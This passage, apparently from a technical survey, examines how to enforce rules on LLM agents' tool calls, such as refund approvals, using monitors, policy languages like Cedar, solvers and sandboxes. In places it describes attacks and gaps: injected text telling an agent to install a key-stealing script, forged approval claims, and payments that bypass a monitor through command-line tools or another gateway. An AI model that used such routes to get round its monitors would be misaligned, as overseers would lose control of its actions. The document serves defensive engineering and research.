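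A model update changes the probabilities without changing the graph. Suppose a new version breaks rule R in 1% of steps instead of 0.1%. After 1,000 steps with the new version, a program that averages over the whole log would have counted about 60 violations in 51,000 steps. It would estimate the risk per run at 0.6%, although the actual risk is now about 4.8%. Starting a new log after each update avoids this error, but leaves the shop with very little data at the time it most needs it.

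Attackers cause a different problem because they don't choose their messages at random from the shop's past conversations. If one wording makes the model skip approval every time, a dishonest customer can use it in every request, even if nobody had used it before. Testing known attacks helps only partly. Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models on prompts sampled from a large set of adversarial instructions. They found, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of the set had more than a 10% chance of making each model leak an email address. This result doesn't cover attacks outside that set.

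### What zero violations can show

Even with stable probabilities and honest customers, a clean log supports only a limited claim. If each run breaks rule R with probability p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded. For tool failure rates, Solko-Breslin and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a more general formula that gives the same result when there are no failures.

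| Independent runs with no violations | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The bound means that if the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean log would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The true rate isn't necessarily close to 3/n.

Only runs that could have broken the rule help bound the risk for a large refund. If one conversation in 20 involves a refund above $100, only about 150 of 3,000 clean conversations are relevant, and the bound for those is 2%. The runs also need to be independent, so the shop can't count each step as a separate test or replay the same message 3,000 times and apply the result to other customers.

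### When an estimate is the right tool

Code can enforce rule R directly, so the shop has little reason to rely on an estimate for it. But no guard can ensure that the assistant judges every broken kettle correctly or asks staff only when necessary. For these behaviours, a measured rate with a realistic margin of error may be the best evidence available. Estimates are also useful for comparing two versions of a model, predicting how many approval requests staff will receive and planning for random failures in the payment service.

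Probabilistic guarantees work best when each error does little harm and nobody can cause the error on purpose. If a customer service assistant wrongly pays a $40 refund in 0.5% of conversations, the average cost is 20 cents per conversation, which may be less than the cost of having staff read every request. The 0.5% rate no longer holds once customers learn how to trigger the mistake.

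## Enforcing rules on the order of tool calls

To enforce rule R on a single order, code has to remember only whether staff have approved it. A monitor that keeps this one fact can sit between the model and the four tools and check every call before it takes effect:

| State | Event | Monitor's response | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| unapproved | model proposes a refund above $100 | refuses | unapproved |
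| unapproved | `ask_human` returns yes | records the approval | approved |
| unapproved | anything else | allows | unapproved |
| approved | anything | allows | approved |

This is nearly the automaton that the product search used on the workflow graph. In that search, a forbidden refund moved the automaton to its broken state. In a live run, the monitor blocks any call that would cause that move, so the run never reaches the broken state. The model still chooses every call, but a state machine now restricts which calls run, even though nobody has drawn a graph of the loop's steps.

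To handle many orders, the monitor keeps a set of approved order numbers and treats every other order as unapproved. It reads the order number and the amount from the refund call.

A monitor can enforce stricter rules by storing more information. To stop the split refunds that rule R allows, it can keep a running total for each order and block any payment that would take an unapproved order above $100. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies monitors with counters like these, including ones that enforce a daily cap on transfers to each recipient. Such a monitor takes little compute to run, but its rules can be hard to analyze. If the rules use two counters that can go down as well as up, no program can always tell whether a set of rules will ever block anything. Ray proves that a program can always tell under several restrictions, mainly that counters only go up and that rules compare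 each one with a fixed limit.

### Why no proposal can break the rule

A monitored run always complies, by the same proof given earlier for a refund tool that checks approvals. The run complies at the start because nothing has been paid, and the monitor blocks any call that would break the rule, so the run continues to comply no matter which calls the model proposes or how many.

Ray proves a general version and adds a second requirement, transparency, which means the monitor never changes a run whose proposals all comply. Without it, a monitor that refuses everything would count as a success. The refund monitor is transparent because it refuses only calls that would break the rule.

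The proof assumes that a refused call has no outside effect and that no payment bypasses the monitor. The monitor must also refuse a call if its own code crashes. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested a set of checks that instead let the call go ahead if one of them crashes. This avoids blocking customers because of a bug but leaves a gap in the guarantee.

### What a monitor can enforce

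Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that if a monitor can only watch a run and stop it, every policy it can enforce is a safety property.

The monitor has to decide after seeing only a finite part of the run. No finite log can show that a run has broken the rule that the customer eventually gets a reply, so the monitor never has grounds to stop a run under that rule. The monitor can enforce "at most 20 calls without a reply" by stopping the run, but then the customer gets no reply.

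The refund monitor is less drastic, since it refuses one call and lets the run continue. Ray shows that if a monitor has to be transparent and can't undo a call, neither refusing a bad call nor replacing it with a better one lets the monitor enforce anything beyond safety properties.

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies more powerful monitors, which can suppress a program's actions without stopping it and insert actions of their own. These monitors can enforce some properties that aren't safety properties. Ray's example is the rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. An edit automaton can enforce this by holding back the payment until the program proposes the confirmation, then releasing both, so no payment is made if the program never proposes the confirmation.

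This trick works badly with an agent loop, because the model normally waits for the result of `issue_refund` before it writes to the customer. The monitor would have to return "paid" while still holding the payment. If the payment service then rejected it, the customer would have a confirmation but no refund. Inserting actions is more practical. For example, code can send a standard message when a run reaches its call limit.

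### Events that the monitor can't prevent

A monitor that can only refuse calls can't even enforce every safety property. Suppose the shop promises to pay within 24 hours of approval. A log showing no payment in the 24 hours after approval is enough to prove a breach, so the promise is a safety property. But the monitor can't prevent the breach, because it can't make the payment or stop time from passing.

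Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's theory to separate actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) generalized this distinction to a range of levels of control.

Engineers had already faced this problem in factories, where a controller can keep a machine from starting but can't prevent it from breaking down. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed supervisory control theory for such systems in the 1980s. They divided events into controllable ones, which the controller can disable, and uncontrollable ones. A set of allowed runs is controllable if no uncontrollable event can take a run out of the set.

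Rule R passes this test because staff answers are uncontrollable, but neither answer breaks the rule. Suppose the shop also wants no refund to go out after a customer withdraws the request, and the payment service takes an hour to pay. The customer may withdraw during that hour, when the monitor can no longer stop the payment. The last event the monitor controls is the call to `issue_refund`, and nobody knows then whether the customer will withdraw.

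Ramadge and Wonham proved that there is always a largest controllable set of allowed runs, which gives the least restrictive supervisor. In this example, no run in that set includes a refund. The shop can learn this before launch and change the process, perhaps by having customers confirm that a request is final.

Their theory also requires the supervised system to be nonblocking, meaning it can finish from every state it can reach. Suppose one team at the shop forbids any refund before the customer has had a reply, so that the customer can correct the card details. Another team forbids any reply before the refund, so that the assistant never promises money the shop hasn't sent. A monitor can enforce either rule alone, but if it enforces both, it rejects every refund and every reply, and the assistant can never finish. A backward search over the monitor's states finds this conflict in advance.

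A nonblocking system always has a compliant way to finish, but the model still has to take it.

### AgentSpec and Agent-C

Two published systems handle a forbidden call quite differently. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a language of triggered rules, each with an event, some conditions and a response. Rule R could look like this:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger issue_refund
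check
    above_100
    !order_approved
enforce
    stop
end
```

AgentSpec checks its rules before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes. The conditions in these rules are Python functions that the developer supplies. AgentSpec's rule language has no word for "before", so `order_approved` has to search the run's history itself. AgentSpec can respond by stopping the run, asking a person, carrying out a fixed action or having the model reconsider. Having the model reconsider gives a weaker guarantee, because the model has to choose a better action.

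Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, introduced in December 2025, puts the order of calls into the language:

```
before(
  issue_refund(order=o, amount=a), a > 100,
  f:ask_human(order=p), p == o && output(f) == "yes"
)
```

A rule can require that a call to `ask_human` about an order return yes before any refund above $100 on that order. Rules can also refer to the tools' data, such as which card the customer originally used.

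Agent-C intervenes while the model is still generating the call. It translates the rules and the run so far into a logical formula, and the solver Z3 tests whether the run could still comply after the proposed call. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With open-weight models, it can go back to the start of the call and make the same choice less likely. With closed models, it lacks the token probabilities to do this, so it sends the whole prompt again. Agent-C allows a call only if Z3 confirms that it complies, so a solver timeout blocks the call. After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C records an error, so it doesn't always produce a compliant alternative.

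Agent-C also accepts rules about what must happen after a call, such as a reply after every refund. Schneider's limit still applies, so if the model stops without replying, Agent-C can mark the run as ending in error but can't make it comply. Its main theorem covers only runs that end without this mark.

The AgentSpec paper tests its rules on a coding agent, a simulated household robot and a self-driving system. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs that the coding agent tried to run in response to risky requests. The paper reports a rate above 90%, which fits these counts if one leaves out 58 programs that didn't contain the requested flaw. About one in six flagged programs were harmless. With the rules on, the robot completed none of its hazardous tasks, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The driving system complied in all eight scenarios. Rules written by OpenAI's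 o1 were less reliable, and one banned pouring liquids altogether, which would rule out watering a plant.

Kamath and colleagues ran both systems on τ-bench, along with DynaGuard, a language model that judges calls against a written policy. With the open-weight model Qwen3-32B as the agent, the results were:

| Guard | Retail: complied | Retail: complied and finished | Airline: complied | Airline: complied and finished | Average time |
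|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% | 333 s |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% | 494 s |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% | 409 s |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% | 480 s |

Agent-C's 100% is expected by design if the test applies the same rules the solver enforces, so the completion rates are more informative. Agent-C's rate was much higher than AgentSpec's in the retail tasks and slightly lower in the airline tasks. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves and used only rejection as a response. Those rules missed some violations, such as forbidden flight cancellations, and a different set might have done better.

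AgentSpec's runs here took 76 seconds longer on average than unguarded ones, even though each check took under three milliseconds in AgentSpec's own tests. Most of the extra time was probably spent on what the model did after a refusal.

One of Agent-C's safeguards relies on the model to record confirmations accurately. The airline and retail policies require the customer's confirmation before some actions, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed` that records it. If the model can call this tool when the customer hasn't agreed, the call satisfies the rule anyway. The refund monitor avoids this problem by taking approval from the staff's response through `ask_human`.

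### Blocking an action and finishing the task

Dantas and colleagues cite τ-bench figures from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), in which a verifier intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions but few tasks ended well. The study tested two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 165 airline and retail tasks. In the baseline, the model called tools directly. In two other designs, the same model also planned each step and then checked its own proposed action, with or without the store's policy in the checking prompt. The verifier was therefore a language model, not code. After three rejections in a row, the program let the last proposal through, which happened in only 28 of 1,980 runs.

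The verifier caught 94% of the non-compliant proposals from GPT-OSS-20B in the retail domain. Depending on the model, domain and design, 0% to 5.3% of tasks ended both safe and correct with a verifier, compared with 0% to 2.6% without one. Adding the verifier barely raised this rate, which was already low, and it multiplied token use by 2 to 2.8. Sah and colleagues call this extra token use the verifier tax.

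Most of the unsafe successes involved invented customer or order identifiers. Models also changed some bookings without first verifying the customer or asking for confirmation. In retail, 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's runs contained an invented identifier. This is hard to reconcile with a 94% interception rate unless the rate leaves out most inventions or the audit also counts blocked attempts. Either way, Sah and colleagues recommend checking whether an identifier came from the customer or an earlier tool result, which ordinary code could do.

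The study gives less evidence that rejection itself causes a task to fail. Runs with a rejection but no tool error reached the right final state 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither and 7.7% for runs with both. These figures include unsafe successes. Safe recoveries were rare, but some samples were tiny, including one group of three retail runs.

We can't use a guard's catch rate to predict how a run will end, because refusing a call changes what the model does next. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically without a guard. After a refusal, one stops safely and the other proposes a new violation, so we can't distinguish them from logs of unguarded runs, however many we collect. In an experiment on 389 tasks with a small language model as the guard, 29 attacks succeeded only with the guard off and 22 succeeded only with it on. Some of these differences may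 be ordinary variation between runs, but they are a good reason to test guards in live runs.

Reddy and colleagues found that blocking bad tool calls with code can raise task success. They added four checks to the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The benchmark's tools accept some changes that the airline's policy forbids. With the checks, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they did not repeat that test. The benchmark scores the final state of the database, so a forbidden cancellation makes the task fail, while blocking it leaves the model a chance to succeed.

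Nearly all of the gain came from the check on cancellations, which was right in all 161 of its refusals. A check on baggage changes was wrong in 40 of its 42 refusals. Correct refusals didn't always help. In one task, the model kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

Agent-C's results are a more direct answer to Sah and colleagues, because Agent-C has the model generate a different call instead of just rejecting the bad one. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of tasks that were both compliant and complete rose from 76.5% to 80.5% in the retail domain and from 42.0% to 43.5% in the airline domain. This shows that strict enforcement doesn't have to reduce task success, but it doesn't show that the failed runs in the earlier study would have succeeded with Agent-C.

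Comparing the guarded results of the two studies would not isolate the effect of the guard, because the studies used different agents, simulated customers and limits on conversation length. They also counted violations differently, since Sah and colleagues audited runs for invented identifiers and missing confirmations, while Kamath and colleagues tested compliance with their written rules. Even without a guard, the Qwen3 models finished 11% to 26% of tasks in compliance, compared with 0% to 2.6% in the other study.

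Kamath and colleagues tested two ways for their system to continue after a refused tool call, using Qwen3-8B and the same rules for both. Going back to the start of the refused call completed 42.1% of retail tasks and 39.3% of airline tasks, while resending the whole prompt completed 36.5% and 36.7%. Both methods complied with the rules in every run.

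## Permission policies and proofs about them

The refund monitor enforces one rule, which a programmer can write directly into its code. A shop with several assistants, forty tools and rules that change every month will probably keep the rules in a separate policy, written in a language designed for permissions. A program called a policy engine checks each call against the policy and allows or blocks it.

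People who call such a policy "verified" may mean any of these claims:

- The engine is correct. For every policy and every call, it reaches the decision that the definition of the language requires.
- A change is safe. The new version of the policy allows nothing that the old version forbade.
- The policy is right. It expresses what the shop wanted.

A machine can prove that an engine is correct and that a change is safe, but it can't prove that a policy is right. A proof only relates formal statements to each other, and the shop's wishes aren't a formal statement. If the shop writes them as a formula, a person still has to judge whether the formula is right, and one we saw earlier omitted the order number.

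### A refund rule in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Cedar Joins CNCF as a Sandbox Project* calls it "fast, safe, and analyzable" and explains that it lets developers manage access rules separately from application code. For each call, the program sends the engine a request with four parts: who wants to act (the principal), the action, what it acts on (the resource), and the context, such as the amount. Rule R could look like this, with `||` meaning "or":

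```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund_assistant",
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
) when {
  context.amount <= 100 || resource.approved
};
```

Suppose the assistant tries to refund $250 on order 1042 before staff have answered. The principal, action and resource match, but the amount is above $100 and the order has no approval. Cedar denies any request that no `permit` policy allows, so the refund doesn't go out. Once staff say yes and the program marks the order as approved, the same request passes.

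Cedar stores no state between requests. The program has to supply the amount and the approval with each request, and Cedar cannot verify either.

To check the engine, Cedar's developers wrote a model of the language in Lean and proved theorems about the model. The production engine is a separate Rust program, which they compare with the model on large numbers of randomly generated inputs. The proofs therefore cover the model, and the evidence that the engine matches it comes from testing.

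### Asking a solver what changed

Suppose a programmer adds a rule about gift cards to the policy file and accidentally types an extra zero in the refund limit, changing it from $100 to $1,000. The shop's tests try a $40 refund and a $5,000 refund without approval. Both versions of the policy allow the first and deny the second, so the tests pass.

A comparison query finds the mistake as follows:

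1. Give each unknown fact a variable. Let x be the amount and let b mean "the order has approval". The other conditions are the same in both versions, so they can be left out here.
2. Write each version as a formula. The old policy allows a refund if x ≤ 100 or b. The new one allows it if x ≤ 1000 or b.
3. Ask for a request that the new policy allows and the old one forbids: (x ≤ 1000 or b) and not (x ≤ 100 or b).
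4. The old policy forbids the request only if x > 100 and b is false. With b false, the new policy allows it only if x ≤ 1000.
5. Any amount from $101 to $1,000 without approval therefore fits, and the solver returns one of them, such as $101.

If the programmer had instead lowered the limit to $50, the solver would search for an amount that is at most $50 and also above $100. It would report that no such amount exists, which proves that the new policy allows nothing extra for any possible amount. Swapping the two policies in the query would show that customers could no longer get refunds of $51 to $100 without approval.

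A careful reviewer might notice the extra zero, but interactions between separate policies are much harder to notice. Suppose someone adds a second `permit` policy that lets the assistant issue refunds to "gold" customers. The original policy hasn't changed, but in Cedar one matching `permit` is enough, so the solver finds that the policies now allow an unapproved $5,000 refund to a gold customer.

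The shop can prevent this with a `forbid` policy, which overrides every `permit`:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Order
) when {
  context.amount > 100 && !resource.approved
};
```

This version can also fail, because Cedar skips any policy whose condition causes an error. If an order's record has no `approved` field, Cedar skips the `forbid` policy, and the gold customer gets the $5,000. Cedar's validator can rule this out by checking policies against a declared data format, provided the real records follow that format.

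A comparison also uses the old policy as its standard. If the old policy already contained the gold rule, the new version can pass the comparison and still break rule R. To test R itself, the shop should have the solver search for any refund above $100 that the new policy allows without approval.

### Why the policy language has to be limited

No tool could answer these queries for every policy if a policy could run arbitrary code. Suppose the old policy refuses everything, and the new one runs some program and allows the refund when the program halts. The new policy allows more than the old one exactly when that program halts, so a tool that could always compare the two would solve the halting problem.

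Cedar avoids this because its policies can't loop, call themselves or define new functions, so every policy translates into a finite formula. Its integers have 64 bits, so arithmetic involves only finitely many values. A solver can therefore always settle the comparison in principle, although a complicated policy may take too long in practice. These restrictions make the language narrower. InfoQ (2026) contrasts Cedar, which covers only permissions within applications, with the general-purpose Open Policy Agent and its language Rego, which also handle infrastructure.

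NVIDIA has applied the same method to OpenShell, its software for running agents under a written policy. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, considers long-running agents whose permissions change as they work, and argues that ordinary permission review fails at that scale. Watson begins with a containment query like the one above, then encodes the full OpenShell policy as formulas and expresses more specialized questions about it as further formulas. The work follows earlier proofs at AWS about permissions for cloud servers and storage.

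When an agent requests more access, the proposed policy will always fail a comparison with the agent's current policy because it allows something new. Comparing the proposed policy with a fixed ceiling on the agent's access is more useful. The solver can show that the proposed policy stays under the ceiling, but someone still has to decide what the ceiling should be.

### What AWS Greenlight proves

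AWS introduced Greenlight as a preview in December 2026. It uses a language model to draft rules from a company's procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). Automated reasoning checks for conflicts between rules and for ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. Before accepting a change, the team can see which recorded calls the change would have blocked. A gateway or sandbox then enforces the approved rules on every tool call and denies access to any tool or network destination that the team hasn't approved.

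Greenlight's analysis does more than compare single requests. Frank Dickson, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), says that its solver covers every order in which the agent might call its tools, and that its rules can depend on what has already happened. It also checks for permissions that are dangerous only in combination. For example, an assistant that can read customer records and email anyone can leak the records.

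The advertising is broader than this. Mzekandaba's article describes the service as providing "mathematical certainty". *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) reports that an AWS executive told partners their customers could "write agent rules in plain language and then enforce them". However, a language model turns the plain-language rule into the formal rule that is enforced. As Dickson points out, mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is the right one.

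According to Dickson, AWS's documentation openly describes the limits of the proofs. The analysis assumes that tools accurately report what they did, so the proof doesn't cover an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another spelling. Some questions get no conclusive answer. The access check covers only the gateway that the developer names, so the agent may still be able to reach a different one. Pogorelec reports that the agent can't bypass the policies because they are enforced outside it, but because the check covers only one gateway, this is safe to assume only for calls that go through that gateway.

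Some policies also can't be formalized. Another analyst, Shashi Bellamkonda, points out that a finance team can set a limit on refunds, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgment with upset customers. Dickson suggests running new rules in a mode that only logs what they would block, and treating each "verified, assuming..." result as a list of things to check.

### Engines with machine-checked cores

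Two research systems from 2026 come closer to proving the engine itself correct, because their decision-making code is written in Lean and the proofs are about that code.

*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine that allows a call only if at least one permit applies, every applicable requirement is met, no prohibition applies, and evaluation produces no errors. An order record without an `approved` field would therefore lead to a refusal, whereas Cedar would skip the policy that produced the error.

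LeanGuard's rules can also refer to past events. Rule R could require that either the amount is at most $100 or staff once approved a refund on this order. The "once" operator can be limited to events about the same order, so an approval for order 1042 doesn't count for order 1043.

Sankar and colleagues give each policy a separate definition in temporal logic and prove that every call the engine allows satisfies that definition. Lean checks the proofs when a developer builds the policy, so no proof has to be checked during a conversation.

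The theorem assumes three things. The adapter, the code that collects facts from the shop's systems, must report them accurately. Every call that matters must go through the engine. *Tether* (2026), which describes another verified engine, addresses this requirement at the level of the whole system. The policy must also be right, but in the experiments a language model drafted the policies and people corrected them by hand.

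*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) also puts the decision in a Lean core, but ordinary Python code translates the policy, passes each call to the core and runs the tools. That Python code is part of the trusted base, as are the descriptions of what each tool does. In one test, a tool that deletes several items was registered with fewer effects than it had, and the engine allowed an undeclared deletion.

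The main example from Shivakumar and colleagues shows how hard it is to write the right policy even with a verified engine. An agent may send Alice the public part of a private report, but only once. The engine enforced each version of the policy exactly as written. The first version checked that the content was public and the address was Alice's, but it also let the agent send her unrelated public text. They added a rule that the text must come from the tool that removes private fields. An attacker's text could still pass through that tool and use up its one permitted run, so they needed another rule about the tool's input.

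### Permissions that run out

Comparing policies one request at a time can miss problems when each permission can be used only a limited number of times. Suppose the assistant has one permission to refund order 1043 and another to refund order 1042, each good for one refund, and the engine tries them in that order. The assistant can refund order 1042 and then order 1043, as the shop intends. Now the shop adds access by widening the first permission to cover either order. Refunding order 1042 uses up the first permission, and the remaining one doesn't cover order 1043, so the second refund fails. The assistant can also now refund order 1042 twice, which the shop doesn't want.

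A better rule for choosing which permission to use wouldn't always help. Suppose one permission covers order 1042 or 1043 and the other covers order 1042 or 1044. When the assistant refunds order 1042, the engine has to use one of them without knowing which order comes next, and either choice may be wrong.

Agenra therefore compares whole sequences of calls. It looks for a match between the remaining permissions under the old policy and those under the new one, such that whenever the old policy allows a call, the new one does too, and the match still holds after the call. If such a match exists, the new policy allows every sequence the old one allowed, however long. Increasing a limit or adding a permission at the end of the list always passes. Agenra finds the match in Python and checks it in Lean, so an incorrect match can't produce a false proof.

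Shivakumar and colleagues tested this on 51 policy changes. The check certified all 21 that kept every old sequence and none of the 30 that lost one. They wrote the changes themselves, so this doesn't show how often the check would succeed on changes made in practice. The check also passed a real change from Dyad, an open-source app builder that raised its free-message limit from five to ten. However, Dyad restores failed messages to the user's allowance and resets the limit after a while. Agenra's model includes neither behavior, so the result covers only successful messages within one period.

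A policy change can preserve every old sequence and still allow new ones that are unacceptable. When Shivakumar and colleagues raised the limit on sending the report, every old sequence still worked, but the agent could also send the report a second time with a second approval. The shop needs to check both what a change breaks and what it newly allows.

### LeanGuard on benchmarks

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench with five Qwen models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. The models made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data, in 28 of 1,390 runs, without LeanGuard and none with it, as expected from the theorem. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the engine only refused a call. When it also returned the broken rule and a hint, success was 70.9%, and the difference from the unguarded models could be due to chance.

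A language model that judged the runs against the full written policy still flagged 6.5% of runs with hints, compared with 9.7% of runs without LeanGuard. Some of these flags were the judge's mistakes, but others involved requirements that the Lean policy left out, which the proof therefore doesn't cover.

On DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents had permission only to read data, which also blocked legitimate work and cut success on ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecom tasks are a fairer test because they rarely require changing anything. On those tasks, the attack success rate fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while ordinary success stayed at about 75%. LeanGuard also can't stop harm in the text of a reply. In customer service and travel, attacks of that kind still succeeded in 30.2% of runs, compared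 with 41.0% without LeanGuard.

Lean can also sometimes repair a refused call. Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 calls that had been refused because of a wrong argument. For 88 of them, Lean found a changed call and proved that the policy allows it, typically in 2 milliseconds. In 64 cases the repair was to send the refund to the customer's original payment method. The replay took place after the runs had ended, so it isn't known how much the repairs would have helped the agents.

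### Approvals the model can't supply

All these engines' proofs about rule R depend on the program recording "staff approved order 1042" only when it is true. If the model could supply that fact as an argument, an email claiming that a manager had already agreed might be enough to release $250.

LeanGuard treats everything the model writes as untrusted. The adapter takes its facts from the backend database and LeanGuard's own record of earlier events, and it never uses text in a tool's result as evidence.

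A true record can still be out of date. Suppose staff approve a $250 refund on order 1042 at 10:00. At 10:05 a colleague refunds $200 of it by phone, and at 10:10 the assistant pays the full $250. Rule R holds because an approval came before the assistant's payment, but nobody would have approved that payment after the phone refund.

LeanGuard ties each customer confirmation to the exact action, its arguments and a fingerprint of the data that the permission depends on. If the shop did the same for staff approvals and included earlier refunds in the fingerprint, the phone refund would change the fingerprint, and the assistant would have to ask again. Each confirmation also works only once. Agenra is stricter and requires a new approval even when the agent produces an identical copy of an approved text.

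To keep an approval single-use, LeanGuard records a reservation before the tool runs. If the engine marked the approval as used only after the payment succeeded, a second call could use it while the first was still in progress. If the payment service times out, the reservation stays and the engine doesn't retry automatically, because the customer may already have the money. The drawback is that a payment that never happened also stays blocked until someone looks into it.

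Even then, the colleague's phone refund could happen in the short gap between the adapter reading the order and the payment going out. To prevent this, the payment service would have to lock the order or check that nothing has changed.

In the τ²-bench experiments, a separate model call simulated the customer's confirmation screen, and an audit found that it sometimes produced incorrect confirmations. The theorem still held in those runs because it covers only whether a matching, unused confirmation exists. A shop would do better with a real button that only the customer or staff can press.

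## Whether every effect passes through the checked boundary

Every proof about the refund monitor assumes that no payment bypasses it. A command-line tool can break this assumption, as in the earlier example where a command pays $250 from the `classify` step. Suppose the loop version gets a fifth tool, the command-line tool `run_command`, to unpack the photos customers send in. The proofs would still be correct about `issue_refund`, but they would no longer cover every payment.

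### Three requirements for a monitor

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, described the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource. It has to meet three requirements:

1. It is always invoked, so no access avoids the check. This is also known as complete mediation.
2. The programs it controls can't alter it.
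3. It is small enough for people to verify.

With only the four original tools, the refund monitor can meet all three. Code sends it every request before a tool runs, no tool can write to its rules or its approval record, and its logic fits on a page. *Causality Laundering* (2026) argues the same for ARM, a monitor that runs as a separate process between a model and its tools. ARM is always invoked only because the deployment has no other path to the tools, and somebody has to ensure that. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) states this assumption explicitly. Its enforcement theorem holds for any model, provided that the monitor intercepts every effect and code extracts the details correctly.

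Adding `run_command` puts all three requirements at risk. One command can start many programs, which open files and network connections without another tool call. If the command runs with the same permissions as the monitor, it may be able to change the monitor's rules. To predict what each command would do, the monitor would have to model the behavior of every program on the machine, which would make it far too large to verify. Writing the rule into the prompt is no substitute because, as *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) points out, the model receives the rule in the same input as the untrusted text the rule is supposed to control.

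For payments, the shop can fix this by having the payment service accept only requests signed with a key that the monitor holds. A script that reaches the service then still can't pay anyone, provided the commands have no access to the key. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) applies this idea to cloud systems, where every interface that can change something rejects all credentials except the broker's. The method is harder to apply to ordinary files, which any program the agent starts may be able to open.

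### What a call reveals about its effect

A monitor can compare the call `issue_refund(1042, 250)` with rule R because the call specifies its effect. It can't do the same for `run_command("python close_tickets.py")`, which specifies only a file to run. Whether that command pays anyone depends on what the file contains, what data it reads and how other computers respond. No analysis of scripts can settle every case, because a script can run arbitrary code and the halting problem applies again.

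The rule determines how specific a tool must be. `send_reply` is specific enough for "write only to the customer who contacted us", but not for "never promise a refund that staff have refused", because the monitor would have to interpret the reply's text.

The simplest remedy is to replace the general tool with a narrow one, such as `unpack_photo(attachment)`. This is probably all the refund assistant needs. A coding agent can't work this way, because it has to run compilers, tests and scripts it has just written.

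### Analyzing scripts and limiting their reach

*Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, describes SaSh, a tool that analyzes a script before it runs by simulating it with symbols in place of unknown values. The paper's main example is a 2015 bug in the updater for Steam, a video game store. The updater worked out the name of its own folder, then deleted everything inside. If the first step failed, the name was blank, and the script deleted every file the user had permission to delete. SaSh finds the bug by following both outcomes of the first step. It found 115 of 116 documented bugs in 61 scripts, compared with 42 for the standard checker, and raised no false alarms on the repaired versions.

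SaSh is a bug finder, though, so a clean result doesn't prove that a script is safe. It assumes that commands succeed unless the script explicitly tests for failure, and it reports only problems that occur even in favorable conditions. Lazarek and colleagues chose this approach because almost any script is dangerous in some environment. SaSh therefore under-approximates a script's behavior, leaving out runs that could happen.

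An operating-system sandbox restricts a script to a list of allowed files and network addresses, whatever the script contains, so it doesn't need to predict what the script will do. If the payment service isn't on the list, and nothing on the list can pay on the script's behalf, no script can break rule R. If the service is on the list, the sandbox allows a $4,000 refund as well as a $40 one.

A monitor at the edge of a sandbox receives file operations and network requests instead of tool names and arguments, so its policy can express fewer rules. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) calls this a semantic gap. A monitor at the tool interface receives the arguments but misses what scripts do.

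### Holding effects until someone has inspected them

*Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a command called `try` that runs another command on a private view of the computer's files. The changes go into a separate layer, and the user then applies or discards them. If a script like the Steam updater tried to delete `/home`, the user would see the deletion before it took effect and could decline it. Lamprou and colleagues designed `try` for accidents, and say that stopping programs that deliberately try to get around it is out of scope.

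Kairos, the system from Hempel and colleagues, treats the agent as hostile. The agent runs in a small virtual machine, which stages its file changes and sends its network traffic through a proxy. A policy releases, refuses or defers each effect. In their example, an online guide tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent commits its work. The policy can't determine whether the script is legitimate, so it defers the change and lets the agent continue on the staged copy. When the agent commits, the script tries to send out a private key, and the policy refuses the request. A language model decides the deferred effects, and the attempt to send the key gives it good grounds to discard the script too.

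If the agent needs the answer to a network request, Kairos has to decide on the request before sending it. Otherwise, Kairos holds the request while the agent continues with a stand-in answer, then decides on it before anything based on that answer leaves the machine.

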